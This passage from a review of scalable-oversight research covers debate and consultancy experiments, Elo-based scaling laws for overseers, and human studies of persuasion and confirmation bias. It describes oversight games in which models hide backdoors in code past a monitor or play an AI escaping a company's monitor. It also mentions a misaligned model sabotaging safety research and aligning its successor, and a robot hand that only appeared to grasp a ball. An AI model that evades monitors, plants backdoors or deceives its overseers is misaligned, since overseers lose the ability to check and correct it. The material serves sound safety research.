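The specialists each bring different knowledge, which more copies of the overseer would not, and no one has to understand the whole answer. However, the method relies on multiple-choice questions whose options match the specialists' fields, and it assumes that the specialists reject options correctly. It also estimates a model's accuracy over many questions, while training that rewards individual outputs requires judging each one. If a specialist hasn't ruled out an answer, the overseer still doesn't know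 whether it is right.

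## Experiments with weaker models as overseers

To measure how much a procedure helps an overseer, researchers need an overseer weaker than the model and correct answers to check the overseer's verdicts against. This is difficult with human overseers, because researchers can't set a person's ability to a chosen level and there is no answer key for questions too hard for every person. Many researchers therefore use a weaker language model as the overseer. They set the gap in ability by choosing which models to pair, and they pick questions whose answers they already know. These experiments are also easy to repeat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to models for one set of experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

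A weak model differs from a human overseer in ways that matter here. It has probably learned from much of the same text as the strong model, so they may share misconceptions that a person wouldn't have. It can't show how people respond to flattery or fatigue. Developers mostly train models to answer questions, which Kenton and colleagues suspect makes the models worse at judging debates. They also call it a key uncertainty whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments at all. These experiments can't resolve that because they use only questions whose answers someone already knows.

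### Debate with and without hidden information

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave every question two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about the answers before a judge, which was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Newer models have long since surpassed all four. In three tasks, the arguing model could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and could show the judge verified quotations from it. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information, so any disadvantage came from being less capable. The ninth task included images.

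The researchers compared three procedures. In direct answering, the judge picks an answer on its own. In debate, two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, the judge questions a single copy that argues for one answer. The researchers ran consultancy twice per question, once with the copy defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Consultancy is easy to beat, since half the time the consultant defends a false answer and nobody contradicts it. Direct answering is harder to beat, but when the article was hidden, debate did so for every judge except Gemma, the weakest. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so even a weak judge got more from the source than from two strong models quoting it.

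On tasks without hidden information, most of the benefit of debate disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance. Gemma did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. In these experiments, debate worked well for giving judges information they lacked but did little to make up for their weaker ability. The mathematician has the whole proof in front of her, so the tasks without hidden information are closer to her situation.

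Giving the judge or the debaters more computation didn't help much either. Three rounds of argument were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made little difference. Letting judges write out their reasoning before the verdict tended to have no effect or to make their verdicts worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

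In ordinary use, a model chooses its own answer. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept it is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. On the five text tasks without hidden information, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 84% without checking anything. The judges behaved somewhat like this, and the consultant convinced them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate made them much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. That is probably a good tradeoff for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

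In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had helped introduce consultancy as a comparison, found the lack of benefit on closed-book tasks a little disappointing. He also pointed out that a more accurate judge is only a first step, since the aim is to train models to be more truthful. Kenton and colleagues did no training. They used debaters that developers had already trained to be honest, which may have weakened the side arguing for a falsehood.

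### Elo scores for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success changes with the gap. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model received one Elo score as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The chance that the Guard wins is

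1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard that is 400 points behind its opponent therefore wins 9% of the time.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) shows that if two equal players each submit the best of several independent attempts, a player with ten times as many attempts gains exactly 400 points. That player wins ten times in eleven, as in the number-drawing game that matched Jones's results in Hex. An overseer 400 points behind could in principle catch up by making ten times as many attempts, but only if there is a reliable way to identify her best one.

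Engels and colleagues then compared each model's game scores with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can reach 1, 6, 11 and 16 along the way can't lose, so more general ability doesn't help a model that has found this strategy.

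The researchers used four games for oversight itself.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. The killer eliminates a player each night, and the group votes one out each day. Greater general ability improved play in both roles, but it helped the villagers detect the killer more than it helped the killer deceive them.

In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and picks a side. On most of the question sets, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading a judge.

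In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a working program, which must still pass its usual tests but fail on one input the model has chosen. The Guard reads the code to decide whether anything is wrong. Here the models hiding faults improved faster than the Guards.

In Wargames, one model plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape succeeded. More capable models were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping. This may be partly because the narrator kept reusing stock material. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the games as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

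### Chains of overseers

A Guard that would lose to a much stronger model might still beat one slightly stronger than itself. If that model can then be trusted, it can act as the Guard for the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. As with rounds of amplification, every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

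Suppose that skill as a Guard and skill as a Houdini both rise one point for each point of general ability. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and a the Guard's head start, meaning how far it outscores a Houdini of the same general ability. Their equations then reduce to

P(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))^(−n).

More steps make each opponent easier but give the chain more places to fail. With a total gap of 1,200 points, the formula gives these chances:

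| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 (Guard beats an equal 91% of the time) | Head start of 800 (Guard beats an equal 99% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 17% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 19% | 83% |
| 12 | 0.0005% | 14% | 81% |

In the middle column with four steps, for example, each overseer faces a model 300 points more capable but has a head start of 400, so it wins 64% of the time. The chance that all four overseers win is 17%. A chain helps a great deal in a game that strongly favours the overseer, but it is useless in an even game, because each overseer is then more likely to lose than to win. A developer would therefore do better to look for a form of oversight that gives the overseer a large head start than to add more steps to one that doesn't.

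Engels and colleagues applied the general version of this calculation to their four games. They estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who moves at random in the other games almost never wins. At this gap, the judge in Debate does hardly better than chance.

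All four figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap. The strongest model in the study had a general rating of 1,377 and the weakest 1,103, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates depend on the assumption that the fitted lines never level off beyond the tested models.

That assumption is doubtful in Backdoor Code. Within the tested range, even the strongest saboteurs didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger models did better because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. They can't improve further in this way once nearly every backdoor works. The 10% is therefore probably too pessimistic for this version of the game, although real sabotage can spread over many files and would be harder to find.

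The estimates are more useful as a warning about how quickly oversight could fail than as predictions for any real system, because the researchers prompted the models to deceive and Chatbot Arena's general ratings partly reflect which style people like.

### From one model generation to the next

The same calculation is relevant to a common argument for optimism. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, has argued by induction that an aligned model can help people align the next, slightly more capable one. He reasons that the new model is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so people can instil good values early and then preserve them. He takes Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, as evidence that the first step has already worked.

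He was replying to Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and had written *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger also considers most current language models pretty well aligned, and he agreed that this kind of induction is the main hope. But he said Anthropic still relies extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

The formula shows how reliable each step must be. Suppose every generation is 100 points more capable than the one before. If overseers beat an equal 91% of the time, each step succeeds 85% of the time, and the chance that the chain is intact falls below half after about four generations. If they beat an equal 99% of the time, this takes about 39 generations. The 91% overseers would also look good in an ordinary test, but they couldn't support a long chain.

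These figures assume that a single failure ruins everything after it. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, disputes this. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". If developers noticed and repaired nine failures in ten, the 39 generations would become nearly 400. Hubinger worries that a misaligned model may help design its own successor. It could sabotage the safety research and align the successor to itself, so that the failure passes down the chain unnoticed. The steps would then also not be independent, which Engels and colleagues do not account for in their model.

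Hubinger also objects that the step from each model to its successor will keep getting bigger, because he thinks capabilities grow exponentially. If the first step in the last example is 100 points and each later step is 20% larger than the one before, the twelfth is 743 points, and the chance of getting through all twelve falls from 81% to 24%. Developers could keep the steps small by training intermediate models, but they would have to pay for those models, and each one would add a step that could fail.

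Whether the gap is widening depends on the scale. Another participant in the exchange had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into something like an Elo score. They replied that taking the logarithm of any exponential gives a straight line, and that top scores on both this index and Chatbot Arena had risen by roughly the same number of points each year.

Hubinger pointed instead to the length of task that models can complete, which the research organisation METR has found doubles at regular intervals. The other participant didn't think this showed a widening gap. A task twice as long can be split in two, and an older model that completes each half 50% of the time would complete the whole 25% of the time. Hubinger doubted that tasks can always be split this way, particularly the task of overseeing a system smarter than the overseer.

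The chain depends on the gap between a model's skill at getting past oversight and its predecessor's skill at providing it, which neither scale measures directly. In Backdoor Code, that gap grew even with equal steps in general ability, because saboteurs gained more from each point than Guards did. In the other three games, it shrank. The argument by induction could therefore hold for some kinds of oversight and fail for others at the same rate of progress.

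### Debate as a source of reward labels

A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge. One pair, Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, was a single real step from one model version to the next. The stronger model proposed a solution, and the judge labelled it correct or incorrect, as an overseer would when deciding whether to give a reward. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The experiment checked each label against hidden tests or an exact answer.

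The researchers hid only the answer key from the judge. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In consultancy, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for something it didn't believe, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in the 2024 experiments. The researchers also tried giving the judge the solution alone, or the solution with only the critic's opening verdict.

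The table gives the percentage of labels that were wrong.

| Strong model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 21.7 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 16.7 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
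| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

Debate helped the first three pairs considerably and made no clear difference to the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they had accepted under consultancy. For the Opus pair, the published figures imply that the older model accepted about 70% of its successor's wrong solutions under consultancy and 47% under debate. The share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 68% to 76%, compared with about 60% before any checking. This is real progress, but 47% is still high, especially since the successor wasn't trying to deceive the judge.

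Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. The submitted program accepted some totals too small for any tree. The judge first approved it after trying mainly the examples in the problem statement. After the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge derived that minimum itself, tested a new case, and rejected the program.

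The gpt-oss judge behaved very differently on a problem about blocking points on a grid. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that credited the program with a nonexistent special rule for zero, then approved it with 99% confidence. Among this judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved real checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in full debate, so a critic can apparently make a judge check less.

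Because they had only five pairs, the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, but a further test fits it. When they replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that was also doing the arguing, the judge improved a great deal under consultancy and hardly at all under debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so that a judge can't do well by always agreeing. Part of the original advantage also came from the wording of the judge's instructions, since the smaller judge gained only 7.3 points from debate when the instructions were simpler.

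In the three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's verdict scored within three points of the critic itself, so their labels were about as good as the stronger model's own assessment of the work. Such labels are useful as long as the stronger model gives its honest opinion. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and this experiment gave the critic no reason to do so.

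Longer debates added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict after the critic's opening alone as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Gemini pair, stopping after the opening cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13. Adding a second independent consultant rather than a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. These results are only about the labels, because the researchers didn't train a model on them.

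The same group had reported a much worse result in February 2026. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% when it saw only the program. The researchers traced this at the time to faults in the benchmark's task descriptions and tests. They later reviewed the whole benchmark and found problems with 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them, which counted as a mistake.

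This explanation is plausible, and the review independently found nine of ten faults users had already reported. It also exposes a weakness in these experiments, which depend on the answer key being right. The successful results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how debate would have done on a corrected BigCodeBench.

The group also tried debate on mathematics but decided not to use it in the main experiments. In one problem about an inequality, the strong model assumed without proof that a certain sequence gave the largest value. The critic accepted the assumption and checked the arithmetic. The final number was correct, so grading based only on final answers would have counted the critic's approval as a success, although nobody had checked the step the proof depended on.

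## Experiments with people as overseers

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test human oversight before models surpass everyone. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts check the result at the end. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

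Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, repeat Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, perhaps by asking each question in many ways and keeping the answers that stay the same. Doctors would then judge the results. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, before experts have pointed out any mistakes, because nobody could point out the mistakes of a model that surpasses the experts too.

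### People with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. Others answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words from the QuALITY collection. Such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but these participants had five minutes. All the questions had four options.

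| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting tested | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, many asked for definitions before asking for an answer, or cleared the conversation and put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

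The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. The researchers left out the best participant in each group. The two had scored 84% and 89% without the model. They may have been very good at trivia and speed-reading, and people who outperform the model can't serve as the weaker overseers in a sandwiching experiment. But leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not.

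Even with that feedback, they were sometimes confidently wrong. The four people's combined vote on the exam questions reached the maximum confidence of 99% in 84 cases, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the gain on exam questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who did not (5.6). This would make sense if people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

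A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they instead copy the answers they don't know from a model that is right 57% of the time, they will score about 76%, without evaluating anything the model tells them. The actual score was 75%. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as it is overall. Long conversations may also just be a sign of hard questions. On the stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

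If the explanation is right, the gain came from people knowing things the model didn't. It would shrink as models learned those things, and it would disappear for an overseer whose knowledge the model already had.

### Assistants that look for faults

A model can also help by criticising work that a person has to judge. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their models wrote critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The researchers found signs that a model could detect a flaw without mentioning it in a critique, which is the informed oversight problem again.

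Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can lead reviewers into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

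A critic that reports imagined problems can do a lot of damage when most of the work is good. Suppose 20 programs in 100 have a bug, and the critic flags 16 of those and 16 of the 80 good ones. Half its alarms are then false. A reviewer who believes them all rejects a fifth of the good programs, and one who checks them all spends half her effort on false alarms. She gains from the critic only if she can tell real bugs from imagined ones. With code, she can often do this by running the program, but a mathematician who is told that a lemma in a long proof is false may find the criticism no easier to judge than the proof.

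Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Current critics are much stronger, but so are the models whose work they criticise.

### Judges who could not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story from the QuALITY collection and had two possible answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive.

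The comparison was again consultancy, with the consultant's answer wrong half the time. The researchers capped transcripts at 900 words in both procedures, so that neither gave the judge more to read. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, whom they chose for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
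| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

With debate, human judges were almost as accurate as the researchers expected someone who had read the story to be. The judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. When the researchers dropped verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. A developer could therefore reward only the outputs that the judge was confident about in training.

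Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore have raised the score further.

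These results come from a gap in information and don't show what debate can do about a gap in intelligence. The judges could have understood the story but didn't have it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. The mathematician couldn't tell from an accurate quotation of page 41 whether the step there is valid. Kenton and colleagues' model judges gained little from debate when nothing was hidden from them.

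### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing model was, by using four different models and choosing from more or fewer drafts. A language model was the judge. More persuasive debaters made its verdicts more accurate, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew with skill. More persuasive consultants made its verdicts less accurate. They improved most when defending the wrong answer, and they had no opponent to contradict them.

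Training a single model on human approval resembles consultancy in this respect. Wen and colleagues' raters, described at the start, accepted a larger share of wrong answers after the model was trained this way. How far that result applies to ordinary training is disputed, but it points in the same direction as Khan and colleagues' result for consultants. The two experiments suggest that persuasive skill is much more dangerous when only one side argues.

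*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and human experts in 18,978 text conversations. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human experts included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

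The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7p.

Coaching the debaters didn't reliably help. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their past conversations, but still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI systems' lead disappeared only when the researchers made them write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Normally, the systems answered almost at once, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims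 in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up (0.05).

Unlike these listeners, an overseer expects mistakes and is trying to find them. The listeners had agreed to chat about politics and didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. The proposals also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show how often persuasion leads a judge to a wrong verdict. But if an overseer can't spot false claims any better than the listeners could, rewarding a model for convincing her does little to make it accurate.

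Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help oversight, because training uses the verdict the overseer gives at the time.

The results do suggest limiting how much a model may write to its judge, as a precaution. At 294 words a reply, a typical conversation contained roughly 1,900 words from the AI system, twice what Khan and colleagues allowed for a whole debate. The drawback, as with low-bandwidth oversight, is that some sound arguments are long, and a judge who never sees the whole of one may reject it.

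### An adviser who is usually right

Consultants in these experiments defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge had good reason to doubt them. A good model is right far more often, so an overseer can do fairly well by accepting all of its answers.

Recchia and colleagues set up this situation in two studies. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. For each question, they gave an estimate, discussed the question with a chatbot, and then revised the estimate. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

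Participants began at 55%, close to guessing, and finished at 71%. If they had simply adopted the chatbot's answers, they would have scored 75%.

That comparison is slightly unfair to them as overseers, because a developer also wants to know which answers deserve a reward. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the chatbot got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer to it. The overall score implies that participants agreed with the chatbot about 82% of the time when it was right. By the acceptance formula, about 80% of the answers they accepted were correct, compared with 75% of the chatbot's answers before any checking.

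Even this small improvement overstates the participants' skill as overseers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In most of the others, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work against a model that deceives competently, or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

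Half the participants first read a short argument, written by the chatbot, for each of the two answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who read the arguments did do better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with model judges.

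The second study gave people more help. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online, without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list might suggest looking up the exact meaning of the main verb.

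The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73% and people who didn't scored 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, a legal answer might cite a real rule and a real exception, then apply the exception to a case it doesn't cover. Someone who looks up the rule and the exception will find both, and may become more confident in the conclusion without having checked whether the exception applies.

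The problem persisted even though participants recorded their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's and, in the second half of the study, earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better using an oversight procedure than consulting a modern model that gave its own answer. Khan and colleagues' 88% result doesn't contradict this, because their consultants had to defend an assigned answer.

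### Whether more time helps

These experiments offer some indirect evidence on whether more time makes people better overseers, but none of them randomly assigned people different amounts of time, which would be the cleanest test.

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people given five minutes answered 49% of the questions about the QuALITY stories correctly, while earlier readers without a time limit had reached about 94% as a group. The questions are meant for any educated reader who has finished the story, so the time limit created most of the gap. We therefore can't draw conclusions from this result about tasks that are hard for other reasons.

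The freelancers' research is more informative, because the same people gave estimates before and after it. During those 20 minutes, freelancers without the list of research questions roughly doubled the odds they placed on the correct answer, on average. But GPT-4 was right three times in four, so someone who only became more convinced of whatever it had written would also have improved on average. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is there to catch, the extra time moved people further from the truth.

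A separate group of ten people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI answer to start from. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may therefore help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, by drawing everyone's score towards the model's own 75%. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters hadn't assigned them at random.

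If this is true, developers should have some overseers work on a question before seeing the model's answer, and give extra time especially to those overseers. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether more time helps or harms people whose first belief is wrong.

Having time to think during an argument may matter too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Consistent with this, their slowed-down AI systems persuaded people less. But those systems also wrote shorter messages with fewer claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more time to think from the effect of reading less.

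### Correcting for what the overseer believes

If people's judgements go wrong in predictable ways, a developer could leave the judgements as they are and interpret them differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what an evaluator believes the AI system did. Their starting example is the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. If a developer knew that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer could treat her good rating as evidence that she likes grasping, and reward real grasps in training.

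They describe each behaviour by a list of features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it knocks something over. Write λᵢ for how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ for how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and rᵢ for how much she values it. Then

true value = Σ λᵢrᵢ and rating = Σ εᵢrᵢ.

Ordinary training treats the rating as the true value. The proposal is to infer the rᵢ from the ratings and the evaluator's beliefs, then apply them to what really happened.

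Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator watches a clip of the hovering hand, believes the hand grasped the ball cleanly, and rates the clip 10. In a second clip, she believes the hand grasped the ball and knocked over a cup, and she rates it 4. So she values a grasp at 10 and a knocked-over cup at −6. The hand in the first clip did neither, so the clip's true value is 0, but ordinary training would have rewarded it with 10.

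If she had rated only the second clip, the developer would know that a grasp and a spill together are worth 4, but not how much each is worth. Lang and Forré work out when such ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the evaluator's beliefs across everything she rates must vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If every grasp in this environment knocked over the cup, for example, the developer wouldn't need to separate the two values.

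The calculation requires the developer to know exactly what the evaluator believes, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. Nobody has even a complete list of the features a person cares about. They show that a less exact model of those beliefs can suffice if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building it from a large AI model, whose internal representations may already contain human concepts in an easily translated form. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

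The freelancers' beliefs about an answer changed as they researched it, and not always towards the truth. This is a practical difficulty for a belief model, which would have to account for how each person reached a verdict as well as what they saw.

The proposal is most useful when the evaluator has misunderstood what happened but another record of it exists, as in a simulation, where the computer records the robot hand's exact position. Lang and Forré themselves give the example of an attempted proof, whose correctness a person may be unable to judge even with everything in front of her. A developer might use a belief model to establish that a mathematician rated a proof highly because she thought it was correct. The developer would then know that she values correct proofs, but would still need a way to find out whether this one is correct.

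## Attempts to get the missing knowledge from the model itself

A model that writes a wrong proof may already contain the information that would show it to be wrong. If developers could extract that information, the mathematician could use it to decide which of the model's proofs to accept, without needing more time, more copies or a better debate. Several lines of research pursue this as an alternative to making the overseer think harder.

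### Checking the output and checking the process

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons for trusting a product such as a solar cell. A buyer can measure how much electricity the cell produces, which Carlsmith calls output-focused verification. Or the buyer can rely on what they know about how the cell was made, such as the maker's record or the principles behind the design, which he calls process-focused verification. He uses "verification" to mean justified confidence, which can fall well short of proof.

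A report on the cell counts as a check on the output if the auditor is independent, but not if the maker pays and staffs the auditor. An AI critic that shares the model's faults doesn't count as a check either.

Few checks on an output work regardless of the process that produced it. Carlsmith's best candidate is factoring, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, whoever supplied them. The usual tests for solar cells, however, work partly because ordinary companies make the cells. The tests might miss a fault in a cell that a superintelligent designer had built to pass them. Carlsmith therefore sees a good part of the alignment problem as a shift in what people can rely on. As models become more capable, people can rely less on inspecting outputs themselves and must rely more on what they know about the process, or on evaluators whose reliability doesn't depend on it.

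He suggests "epistemic bootstrapping", in which people start with what they can verify now, use it to establish which AI systems deserve trust on which tasks, and then use those systems to verify more. He points out that most human knowledge already rests on trust in experts, track records and incentives.

Each extension needs a reason to believe that the trust carries over. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check only the first two. They train a model on the first level, confirm that it also does well on the second, and infer that it will do well on the third. The inference fails if the model can tell which problems people can check and behaves differently on the rest.

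Process-focused verification also has a drawback for training. A developer who can check outputs can reward the good ones. Carlsmith notes that it is less clear how confidence in a process would help produce better outputs. If the developer learns that the model is unreliable on the third level, she still has no correct answers to train it on.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

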